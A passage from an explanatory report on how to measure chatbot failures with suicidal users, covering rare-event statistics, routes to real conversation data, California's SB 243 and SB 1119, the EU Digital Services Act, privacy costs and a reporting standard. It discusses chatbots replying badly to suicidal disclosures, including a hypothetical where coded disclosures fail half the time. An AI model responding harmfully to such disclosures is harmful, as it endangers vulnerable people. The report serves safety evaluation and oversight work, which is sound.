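These methods are about rare replies, whereas the main difficulty with suicidal users is that the people and their messages are rare. Suppose a chatbot replies badly to one plain disclosure in 10,000, but to half of all disclosures in a private code, which 1% of suicidal users employ. Its overall failure rate among suicidal users is

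0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.51%

About 98% of the failures involve the code. An evaluator who has only plain disclosures could measure the rate of 1 in 10,000 exactly and still miss nearly all the harm.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, describe a method that needs only a model's replies and reaches a rare event in steps, for instance the worst tenth of replies, then the worst tenth of those. Three such steps reach an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. They tested the method on excessively long and repetitive replies, using an artificial distribution of prompts built from another model's vocabulary. They say the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Any rate measured on invented messages about suicide has the same limitation.

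### Four routes to real conversations

| Route | Who is included | Best use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consented donation | Volunteers | Whole histories, with follow-up | No rate for users in general |
| Secure research access | A random sample of all users | Failure rates with a known denominator | No outcomes without other records |
| Shared aggregates | Users whom the company's detector recognised | Trends and comparisons | Outsiders can't check the labels |
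| Incident reports | People who were harmed or complained | New kinds of failure | No denominator |

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) propose combining donated transcripts with clinical records. Clinicians would report suspected chatbot-related episodes, patients would donate their transcripts, and researchers would link these to outcomes that transcripts lack, such as later admissions, changes of medication and self-harm. Morrin and colleagues say this would move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators". That is only partly true, because clinicians would report only the patients they see. Their records could supply the cases for a case-control study, but the controls would have to come from elsewhere.

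Companies' logs are the obvious source of data on suicidal users. In March 2026, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies, held a workshop on chatbots and suicide with more than 50 participants. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) reports that participants repeatedly called for neutral infrastructure, such as a trusted third party that would hold sensitive conversations and make them available to researchers. Participants also broadly agreed that it isn't enough for companies to evaluate their own systems against their own rubrics. OpenAI hosted the workshop, so at least one company with the data was willing to hear these views. In June, Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* (2026) stated that the infrastructure for coordinated action did not yet exist.

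Companies have shared aggregate data more readily, including the patterns Transluce used for its simulated users. Aggregates can cover far more people than data donations can.

### What the law requires

California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*, they must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and their protocols for responding to suicidal ideation and for preventing the chatbot from discussing suicide with users. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, and the office will publish data from the reports. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the reports contain no personal information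 about users.

A count of referrals is hard to interpret. A total of 100,000 could mean 100,000 people with one referral each or 5,000 people with twenty each. The count could rise because the product has more users, because more of them are suicidal, or because the company lowered its threshold for making a referral. A company whose detector misses most crisis conversations would report a low count, which could falsely reassure readers.

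An earlier version of the bill would also have required companies to report how often suicidal ideation occurred and to undergo regular third-party audits, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That frequency would have been the denominator that the referral count lacks, although each company would still have measured it with its own detector.

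In 2026, the legislature passed another bill, SB 1119, which concerns children. Its sponsor's summary, published by the California State Senate, lists mandatory independent audits and an incident reporting mechanism under the Attorney General. A California Legislature analysis of one version of the bill describes a process for qualified researchers to get anonymised, aggregated audit data. The audit reports themselves stay confidential, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed a set of child-safety bills that includes limits on chatbots, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Aggregated audit data could show which operators fail children most often, but researchers would need individual conversations to find out why.

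The EU has a stronger right of access, but it covers very large online platforms and search engines. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from these services to study systemic risks, which include serious harm to mental well-being. It applies only to services designated by the European Commission, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The provider of a chatbot without that designation has no duty under Article 40 to share data, even if many suicidal people use the chatbot.

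### What access can cost

Even a table of counts can identify someone if it reports that a small region had one suicidal 15-year-old. Morrin and colleagues suggest separating identifiers from the text, keeping the data in secure research environments and limiting who has access. These measures suit the kind of third party the workshop participants wanted. They also make it harder for other researchers to check a result, but that seems acceptable for this material.

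People may also stop confiding in chatbots if they know that someone could read what they write. Saltz and Leibowicz explain that many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear a forced rescue or hospital stay. As far as they knew in early 2026, no AI company passed self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to human support. If research access changed that, or users believed it had, users would be harmed and the data would become less reliable. If a tenth of the people who would have disclosed suicidal thoughts kept silent, the recorded number of crises would fall by 10%, which would look like progress, and the people left in the data would be those least afraid of intervention.

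A company could measure this effect by first showing a new notice about research to a random half of its users and comparing how many in each half disclose suicidal thoughts. At a base rate of 0.15%, about a million users in each half would be enough to detect a 10% relative drop in disclosure. Large companies have that many users, and the result would be useful to have before a rule applies to everyone.

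Using old, de-identified chats reduces users' fear that researchers will send someone to their home, since researchers who read the chats months later can't do so. They also can't help a user who was in danger. A study of live conversations needs clinicians on call and must clearly tell users what will happen if they disclose a suicide plan.

Good sampling also puts more strain on reviewers. If crises make up 0.2% of all conversations, a reviewer reading random chats sees one in every 500. In the two-stage audit, about one conversation in ten is a crisis, and nearly one in three of the flagged conversations is. The large weights also make it necessary for two people to read each conversation independently, which doubles the exposure. The obvious remedies are shorter shifts and more reviewers. Having an LLM judge remove the worst conversations first would spare the reviewers, but it would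 also remove the cases the study is about.

### A reporting standard

Any claim about suicidal users should come with enough information to work out how many of them it rests on. For the two-stage audit, a complete report could look like this:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Distinct high-risk people | 211 |
| Crisis conversations | 301, of which 300 flagged and 1 unflagged |
| Distinct test prompts or personas | None (all conversations were real) |
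| How the cases were found | Reviewers read 1,000 of 5,000 flagged and 2,000 of 995,000 unflagged conversations |
| Estimated sensitivity of the screen | 75%, and possibly as low as 39% |
| Failures among people with flagged crises | 12 of 210 people (5.7%, 95% interval 3% to 10%) |
| Failures among people the screen missed | 1 of 1 person (95% interval 2.5% to 100%) |

The last two rows stay separate because a combined rate would depend almost entirely on one person. Counting people rather than conversations also keeps someone with thirty conversations from being counted thirty times. The report should also include the severity of the cases and the model version.

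The same form works for other kinds of test. For the refusal study by Nepal and colleagues, the entries would be zero suicidal users, 2,550 scripted conversations and 15 opening messages. For a simulation, researchers would enter the number of personas instead of prompts, and again zero high-risk people.
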